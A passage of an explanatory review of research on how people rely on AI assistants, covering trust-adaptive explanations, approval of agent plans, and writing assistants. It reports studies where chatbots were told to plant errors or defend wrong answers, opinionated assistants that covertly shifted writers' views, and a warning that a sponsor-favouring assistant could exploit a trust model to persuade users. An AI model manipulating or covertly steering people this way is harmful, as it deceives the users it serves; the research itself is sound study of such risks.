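The study tested explanations chosen according to the user's level of trust. The science quiz used both a well-calibrated assistant and an overconfident one, while the doctors' diagnosis task used only a well-calibrated one. At moments of low trust, supporting explanations reduced under-reliance by 13% to 31%, and the sum of over-reliance and under-reliance by 9% to 38%. At moments of high trust, counter-explanations reduced over-reliance by 10% to 23%, and the same sum by 19% to 36%. Because the sum fell in both cases, the explanations did more than make people accept or reject everything.

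Showing the same explanations with every answer worked less well. Always showing the doctors supporting explanations made them less accurate overall. In the quiz with the overconfident assistant, people with high trust did worse with constant counter-explanations than with no explanations. Srinivasan and Thomason suggest that people who always see explanations see many misleading ones and stop taking them seriously.

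A smaller test used a real language model, Llama 3.1 8B, with 30 people in each group.

| Measure | No adaptation | Adaptation to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice rejected when trust was low | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Wrong advice accepted when trust was high | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Sum of over-reliance and under-reliance at these moments | 83.5% | 68.2% |
| Correct final answers at these moments | 58.4% | 67.8% |

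With two options, switching at random gives a sum of 100%, so the fall from 83.5% to 68.2% means people were better at telling right advice from wrong, though still far from reliable.

Two features of the design make the size of the benefit uncertain. The supporting explanations came with a 15-second wait, which may account for some of their effect. The comparisons also cover only moments when trust was high or low, and the explanations could change how often such moments occurred and for whom. So by the later questions, the low-trust participants in the two groups may have differed, even though the researchers assigned participants at random.

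The method would be hard to use outside the laboratory. Few chatbot users would put up with rating their trust after every question, and the researchers could not reliably infer trust from behaviour alone. Srinivasan and Thomason acknowledge that a person who rates an excellent assistant 9 out of 10 may be well calibrated. Such a person would gain little from being regularly prompted to doubt its answers.

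They also warn that others could use a model of people's trust to manipulate them. For example, an assistant that favours a sponsor could use supporting explanations to persuade a borrower just as the borrower begins to doubt its recommendation.

### Approving an agent's plan

Some assistants, called *agents*, carry out tasks as well as answering questions. An agent can book a flight or pay a bill, so a user may discover an error too late to fix it. A common safeguard is to show the user a plan for approval or ask permission before each step.

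*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested both safeguards with 248 people. An agent based on GPT-3.5 wrote a plan for each of six everyday tasks and then carried it out in a simulation. Some participants could edit the plan, some could supervise and correct each step, some could do both, and some could do neither. All participants said whether they trusted the plan to produce the right outcome. The trust figures in the table come from people who could only watch.

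| Task | Agent's original plan | People who trusted the plan | Correct result, watching only | Correct result, editing and supervising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two currency exchanges | Flawed | 89% | 0% | 13% |
| Credit card payment | Flawed | 79% | 78% | 75% |
| Television repair booking | Flawed | 90% | 44% | 52% |
| Changing alarms | Good | 94% | 95% | 82% |
| Return flights | Good | 87% | 98% | 90% |
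| Trip to Japan | Good | 81% | 6% | 22% |

Trust hardly varied between tasks, while the agent's success rate ranged from 0% to 98%. On average, participants trusted the flawed plans about as often as the good ones (86% and 87%). The flawed plans were all for tasks that people in a pilot study had considered riskier, so participants would have been better calibrated if they had simply been more cautious about risky tasks.

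Neither editing the plans nor supervising the steps made people's trust better calibrated. He and colleagues counted trust as calibrated if a person trusted a plan that experts rated as perfect or distrusted any other plan. By this measure, about 50% of judgements were calibrated in every group. The measure is strict because it ignores whether a plan worked. The flawed credit card plan usually did, while the good plan for Japan usually failed when the agent chose an unsuitable itinerary. But participants would not look well calibrated by a measure based on results either, since 89% of those who could only watch trusted a currency plan that never worked.

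In the currency task, most people who could edit the plan did not fix its flaw before approving it. The user wanted two transactions, and the plan put both in one step. The agent could perform only one action per step, so it left one out, even though people had learned about this rule in a tutorial. Others damaged plans that were already good. In the alarm task, the share of correct results was 92% among people who could not edit the plan and about 79% among those who could.

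Supervising the steps helped most with the trip to Japan, where people could see that the agent had chosen the wrong itinerary and correct it. More than three quarters of the supervised trips still went wrong. Across all six tasks, 54% of results were correct for people who only watched, compared with 56% for those who both edited and supervised. The second group also found the work more demanding.

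People with more experience of language models reported more trust in the agent, but their trust was no better calibrated. People with more experience of automated assistants were slightly worse at judging whether the agent had carried out a task correctly (a correlation of −0.20). These correlations do not support the idea that people learn to supervise agents simply by using them, though they also do not show that experience made people worse at it.

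GPT-3.5 is several generations old, and a newer agent would probably make fewer of these errors. Supervision could then be harder to justify, since users would approve more correct steps for each mistake they caught. Participants also risked none of their own money, and the bonus of 5 pence for each good plan and each correct result was little reward for closely reading a plan of ten or more steps.

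He and colleagues recommend adapting the user's involvement to the task and the person instead of requiring the same amount every time. For example, involvement could depend on how serious a mistake would be. An agent arranging a loan could compare lenders without asking, because a poor search is easy to repeat. Before signing the contract, it could show the borrower the total cost and the early-repayment clause, because a minute's reading might prevent a mistake that would cost thousands of euros.

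## Reliance on AI writing assistants

Suppose the borrower asks an assistant to draft a letter to the lender contesting the early-repayment penalty. The draft is polite and well organised, and its second paragraph begins "While I accept that the fee was part of our agreement". The borrower never meant to accept that, because the contract barely mentions the fee. But the sentence sounds like ordinary courtesy, so the borrower leaves it in.

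Reliance is harder to judge when an assistant drafts a letter than when it answers a question, because a letter has no single correct version and the borrower can use only part of the draft. The assistant also wrote the concession that the fee was valid into the letter without presenting it as advice. If it had recommended making that concession, the borrower might have asked why.

### Measuring what writers keep

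Most measures of reliance in writing count how much of the assistant's text a person uses. For example, suppose the assistant offers 40 suggestions of ten words each while a borrower writes a 200-word letter. The borrower accepts 12 of them, then later deletes two and rewrites three, keeping 20 of the 30 words in those three. Four of the 40 suggestions contain a false statement. The borrower accepts three of these and later corrects one.

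| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate | Suggestions accepted ÷ suggestions shown | 12/40 = 30% |
| Modification rate | Accepted suggestions later changed or deleted ÷ suggestions accepted | 5/12 = 42% |
| Retention | Accepted words still in the letter ÷ words accepted | 90/120 = 75% |
| AI share | Assistant's words in the letter ÷ all words in the letter | 90/200 = 45% |
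| Errors left in | False statements still in the letter ÷ false statements offered | 2/4 = 50% |

These measures can differ widely for the same writers. In *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues, 2026), 149 people in India and the United States wrote short texts, such as a description of a favourite food or a request for two weeks' leave. OpenAI's GPT-4o suggested up to ten words at a time, which writers could accept by pressing Tab. Writers who received no special information accepted only 8.7% of the suggestions, but 36% of their finished text came from the AI. The program fetched a new suggestion every half-second, so writers could ignore most of them and still take much of their text from the rest.

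Gao and colleagues define the modification rate as a share of all suggestions, but the 11.4% they report for these writers is higher than the acceptance rate. That would be impossible under their definition, so they may have divided by accepted suggestions instead.

A log of accepted suggestions also misses ideas that a writer takes from the assistant and rewords. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) explores measures based on how similar a person's text is to the AI's, which could detect some of this borrowing. People normally write in bursts that end in a pause or a revision, and *Does AI Assistance Leave a Temporal Fingerprint?* (2026) examines whether changes in that rhythm reveal how much a person has delegated to an AI. It also measures how much of the AI's content survives.

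Except for errors left in, these measures show how much people rely on the assistant, not whether they should. A borrower who keeps 90% of an excellent letter may be well calibrated. Keeping even one sentence is relying too much if that sentence concedes the fee.

### Planting flaws in writing advice

Researchers can give a writing task right and wrong answers by planting flaws in the AI's suggestions. In *Think Before You Accept*, Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026) had students in a data science course write a short proposal for analysing educational data. GPT-4.1 then gave each student eight suggestions for revising it. Four were sound, and the other four contained an invented or misapplied theory with fictitious references, an irrelevant data source, an illogical interpretation of possible results, and advice to put the main hypothesis after a long background section.

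Some students simply accepted or rejected each suggestion, while others also had to write down their reasons. The comparison covers 129 students.

| Group | Sound suggestions accepted | Flawed suggestions accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject only | 81% | 65% | 16 points |
| Written reasons required | 86% | 41% | 45 points |

Having to give reasons helped students tell sound suggestions from flawed ones, rather than just making them more reluctant to accept advice. The effect is large for such a simple requirement, although students still accepted two in five of the flawed suggestions. Their reasons were often superficial, and some showed gaps in subject knowledge, so the requirement may have worked partly by slowing them down. The requirement also suits a list of eight suggestions better than autocomplete, where writers would have to justify a few words at a time.

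Many commercial assistants make it easy to accept every revision. Tao and colleagues note that they typically list many revisions and then offer to apply them all. Accepting everything takes one click, while choosing among the revisions requires users to judge and act on each one.

### Signs of over-reliance in interaction logs

An assistant could step in before a writer submits a flawed text if over-reliance were visible in how the person works. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, looked for such signs in the clicks, scrolling, typing, copying and pauses of 77 people. Each person used a chatbot based on GPT-4 for three kinds of task, with 15 minutes for each attempt:

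- **Survival quiz:** Participants ranked items by how useful they would be after a crash on the moon or in a desert, once with the chatbot and once without. The chatbot defended a wrong ranking, which for the moon put a box of matches third of 15 when it belonged last. Over-reliance was how much worse people did with the chatbot than without it.
- **Article summary:** Participants summarised a 700-word article about sneezing. The chatbot had instructions to introduce 11 errors, and over-reliance was the share of these in the finished summary.
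- **Trip plan:** Participants planned a visit to Copenhagen and could search the internet. The chatbot had instructions to give 20 pieces of false information, such as wrong admission prices, and the researchers counted how many ended up in the plan.

The last two scores penalise only over-reliance. Someone who ignored all of the chatbot's good text would get a perfect score, and someone writing a short summary could avoid an error by leaving out the subject.

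Liu and colleagues divided the logs into overlapping stretches of 10 to 60 seconds, used a neural network to compress each stretch into a list of numbers, and grouped similar stretches. They then examined the groups with unusually high or low over-reliance and described five patterns.

| Behaviour | Task | With high over-reliance | With low over-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | Trip plan | Five or six copy-and-paste actions a minute, often of whole paragraphs | One to three a minute, sometimes followed by editing |
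| Starting | Summary and trip plan | No matching pattern | Reading the task before using the chatbot |
| Consulting | Quiz | Returning to the chatbot's answer for each item | Reading its answer, then ranking the items alone |
| Editing | Summary | Scrolling quickly and pasting long passages | Making small changes in specific places |
| Hesitating | Quiz | Pausing, questioning the chatbot, then accepting its answer | No matching pattern |

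The hesitation pattern suggests that a follow-up question is not always a check. The writer of one message in this group, "But there is no air on the moon?", had noticed a problem, but was asking the same chatbot that had made the error and had instructions to defend it. One participant said that after discussing their disagreement with the chatbot, "it convinced me".

It is unclear how well these patterns would identify over-reliance in a new user. Liu and colleagues' analysis produced 154 groups of similar behaviour. They kept the 54 whose average over-reliance differed by no more than 0.15, on a scale from 0 to 1, in data they had set aside. Only 18 of these were associated with unusually high or low over-reliance. The researchers give no overall rate of correct predictions and acknowledge that they have too little data to build a predictive model.

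Selecting only the groups that held up also makes them look more dependable than they may be. The hesitation pattern covered only nine people. The analysis gave every stretch of behaviour the person's score for the whole task, so it does not show that a particular paste led to a particular error. The time limit may also have encouraged copying, and participants were told to use the chatbot or risk lower pay. The patterns are therefore better suited to deciding when to highlight a price or a name for checking than to judging who relies on AI too much.

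### Opinionated writing assistants

Studies that plant errors in an assistant's output don't measure how the assistant influences a text that contains no errors. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, while others received suggestions from a version of GPT-3 instructed to argue for one side. Another 500 people judged the opinions in the posts, and the writers answered a survey about their own views.

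*Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) reports that writers with a biased assistant were twice as likely as those without one to write a paragraph agreeing with it. They were also more likely to express the same opinion in the survey afterwards. The survey result matters more for trust, because a writer might accept a sentence to finish a paid task without believing it.

A larger study published in *Science Advances* in March 2026 found the same kind of shift on other subjects. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* lists standardised testing, the death penalty and voting by felons among the topics. More than 2,500 people took part, according to Science News Explores' *Sneaky*. Participants' attitudes moved towards the assistant's position, even among people who used none of its text, according to Scientific American. A study that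 measured only accepted text would have missed the influence on those people.

According to Scientific American, participants generally did not think that the suggestions were biased or that their own views had changed. Dolan (2026) also calls the influence covert in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*.

Warnings did not help either. People's attitudes still shifted when the researchers told them, before or after writing, that the AI was biased. This resembles the weak effect of labels about flattery. By contrast, the notice tested by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, which halved a chatbot's persuasive effect, stated the position the chatbot would argue for. Even that might help a writer less than a reader, because a writer who knows which way the assistant leans can discount its arguments but cannot easily tell what they would have thought of without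 it.

Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, suggest how this influence works. They interviewed 19 people who had just written with an opinionated assistant, showing each a replay of their session, and analysed 1,291 of the sessions from the 2023 experiment. Suggestions appeared when a writer stopped typing for about two seconds. Writing researchers commonly treat pauses of about that length as the point where a writer switches from typing to planning, so the suggestions arrived just as writers were deciding what to say next. Interviewees said they went from thinking of ideas to judging whether they agreed with the assistant's.

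An AI writing assistant can influence writers even when they accept only the suggestions they agree with. One interviewee had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted suggestions critical of it because they "weren't wrong". Each suggestion can be true, or close enough to the writer's opinion, while the selection as a whole is one-sided. Two interviewees rejected suggestions they disagreed with but then wrote arguments against them, so the assistant still influenced what they wrote about.

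The logs show the same tendency on a larger scale. Writers with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness than those who wrote alone, and writers with the positive assistant wrote more about global connections. When writers saw at least one suggestion on a topic, the odds that the topic appeared in their finished text were about four times as high. When Bhat and colleagues counted only words people had typed themselves, the odds were still 1.65 times as high.

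These odds probably overstate the assistant's influence, because it based its suggestions on what people had already typed. Someone who had begun a sentence about addiction was more likely to see a suggestion about addiction. Comparing the groups avoids this problem, because the researchers in 2023 assigned the assistants at random.

On average, the assistant wrote 31% of the text, but people who used it finished only about 7.5% sooner than those who wrote alone. Reading and judging suggestions took up much of the time that accepting them saved.

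The evidence on opinionated assistants comes largely from overlapping teams. Mor Naaman of Cornell University worked on the 2023 experiment, the *Science Advances* study and *Reactive Writers*. Findings on other kinds of bias are less consistent. *Contaminated Collaboration* (2026), a study of gender bias in students' writing, cites research by Baumler and Daumé in which stereotypes persisted in co-written stories even when the assistant suggested words that went against them. A single suggested word may not be enough to redirect a writer who already has a story in mind.

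AI assistants can also influence what people say when asked to help only with style. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) examines nine models that draft a social media post from someone's argument or "improve" a finished one, and treats both as ways for a model's bias to enter public debate. LinkedIn already offers to "improve" users' posts. A borrower who asks an assistant to make an angry letter more professional may not think to check whether the new version still makes the same complaint.

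### Voice, meaning and motives

Writers judge a suggestion by whether it is well written, sounds like them, and says what they mean. The people Bhat and colleagues interviewed accepted suggestions because they agreed with them, admired the prose, found accepting easier than composing, or saw the suggestion as a default they could change later. They rejected suggestions they disagreed with and those that did not sound like them, seemed unoriginal, or interrupted their thinking.

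Some interviewees trusted the content because it was well written. One thought the vocabulary sounded like that of someone who had researched the subject, and so began to believe what the assistant wrote. Two said they accepted later suggestions without reading them to the end. This performance-based trust rested on the assistant's fluency and led them to check its writing less.

Suspicion of the assistant's motives was rarer. One interviewee noticed how positive the suggestions were and thought the assistant had an agenda. That person resisted most of them but accepted a few while exploring how the tool worked. Two others also found the assistant intrusive, but their complaints were about its ability to help them rather than its motives: one thought its ideas were unoriginal, and the other, a trained writer, disliked where it took the text.

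Users cannot tell why an assistant changed their meaning from the change alone, and the same is true of a wrong answer. The assistant may have conceded the fee because it had learned that polite letters begin with concessions, or because its maker has an arrangement with the lender.

Writers' sense of control is poor evidence that a text still says what they mean. Bhat and colleagues' interviewees felt in control because they could always reject or edit a suggestion. One reasoned that they had not been influenced, since they had turned some suggestions down. But people often leave text unedited even when they can change it. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 1,501 adults in the UK gave their views on political statements as a rating, bullet points or a paragraph. An AI then wrote a paragraph for them, which they could edit until it reflected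 their opinion. They edited only 23% of these paragraphs, and the typical edited version was still 96% similar to the original.

Writers may leave a paragraph alone because it is accurate or because it is close enough. The study found that AI assistance distorted how others perceived the writers and their opinions, so a writer's approval does not guarantee that readers will get the right impression.

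The experiment by Gao and colleagues comes closest to testing whether beliefs about an assistant's principles affect what writers keep. Before writing, some participants saw charts of the AI's supposed values, such as how it ranked family, work and religion. These values came from GPT-4o's answers to questions from an international values survey. The AI share of the finished text was 24% in the group that saw the charts and 36% in the group that did not. The acceptance rate was similar in the two groups (7.7% and 8.7%, respectively).

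Two other groups filled in the values survey themselves before seeing the AI's values, and one of them saw both sets side by side. Neither had a significantly lower AI share than the group that saw no charts. Gao and colleagues report an average reduction of 20% across the three groups, but only the first group's result is clear evidence of an effect. The statistical test for that result also appears to treat each person's two texts as coming from different people, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

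It is also unclear whether distrust of the AI's values caused the reduction. Participants whose values differed more from the AI's used less of its text, but those who were shown the differences did not rely on it less than those who saw only the AI's values. Most of the suggestions were neutral on the values in the charts. The charts may instead have reminded people to write about their own lives. About 60% of the texts by participants who were shown the differences contained personal details, compared with 39% of those by participants who saw no charts. The charts could also have lowered performance-based trust, as information about motives did in the experiment with the DISARM interface, but Gao and colleagues did not ask how competent the AI seemed.

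No published study appears to have asked writers both how well an assistant writes and whether it respects their meaning or pushes a view, and then tested which answer better predicts what they keep of its text. Liu and colleagues asked participants whether the chatbot was reliable and whether they were suspicious of its intent, but did not report whether either answer predicted the errors participants left in. The questions would not have separated the two kinds of trust cleanly, because the reliability question listed "honesty" and "friendship" as related words.

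The interviews suggest that many writers check whether a sentence is well written and whether they agree with it, but think less about why the assistant offered that sentence instead of another. The borrower's letter could easily pass the first check. It might also pass the second if the borrower reads "I accept that the fee was part of our agreement" as politeness, although the lender may read it as an admission.
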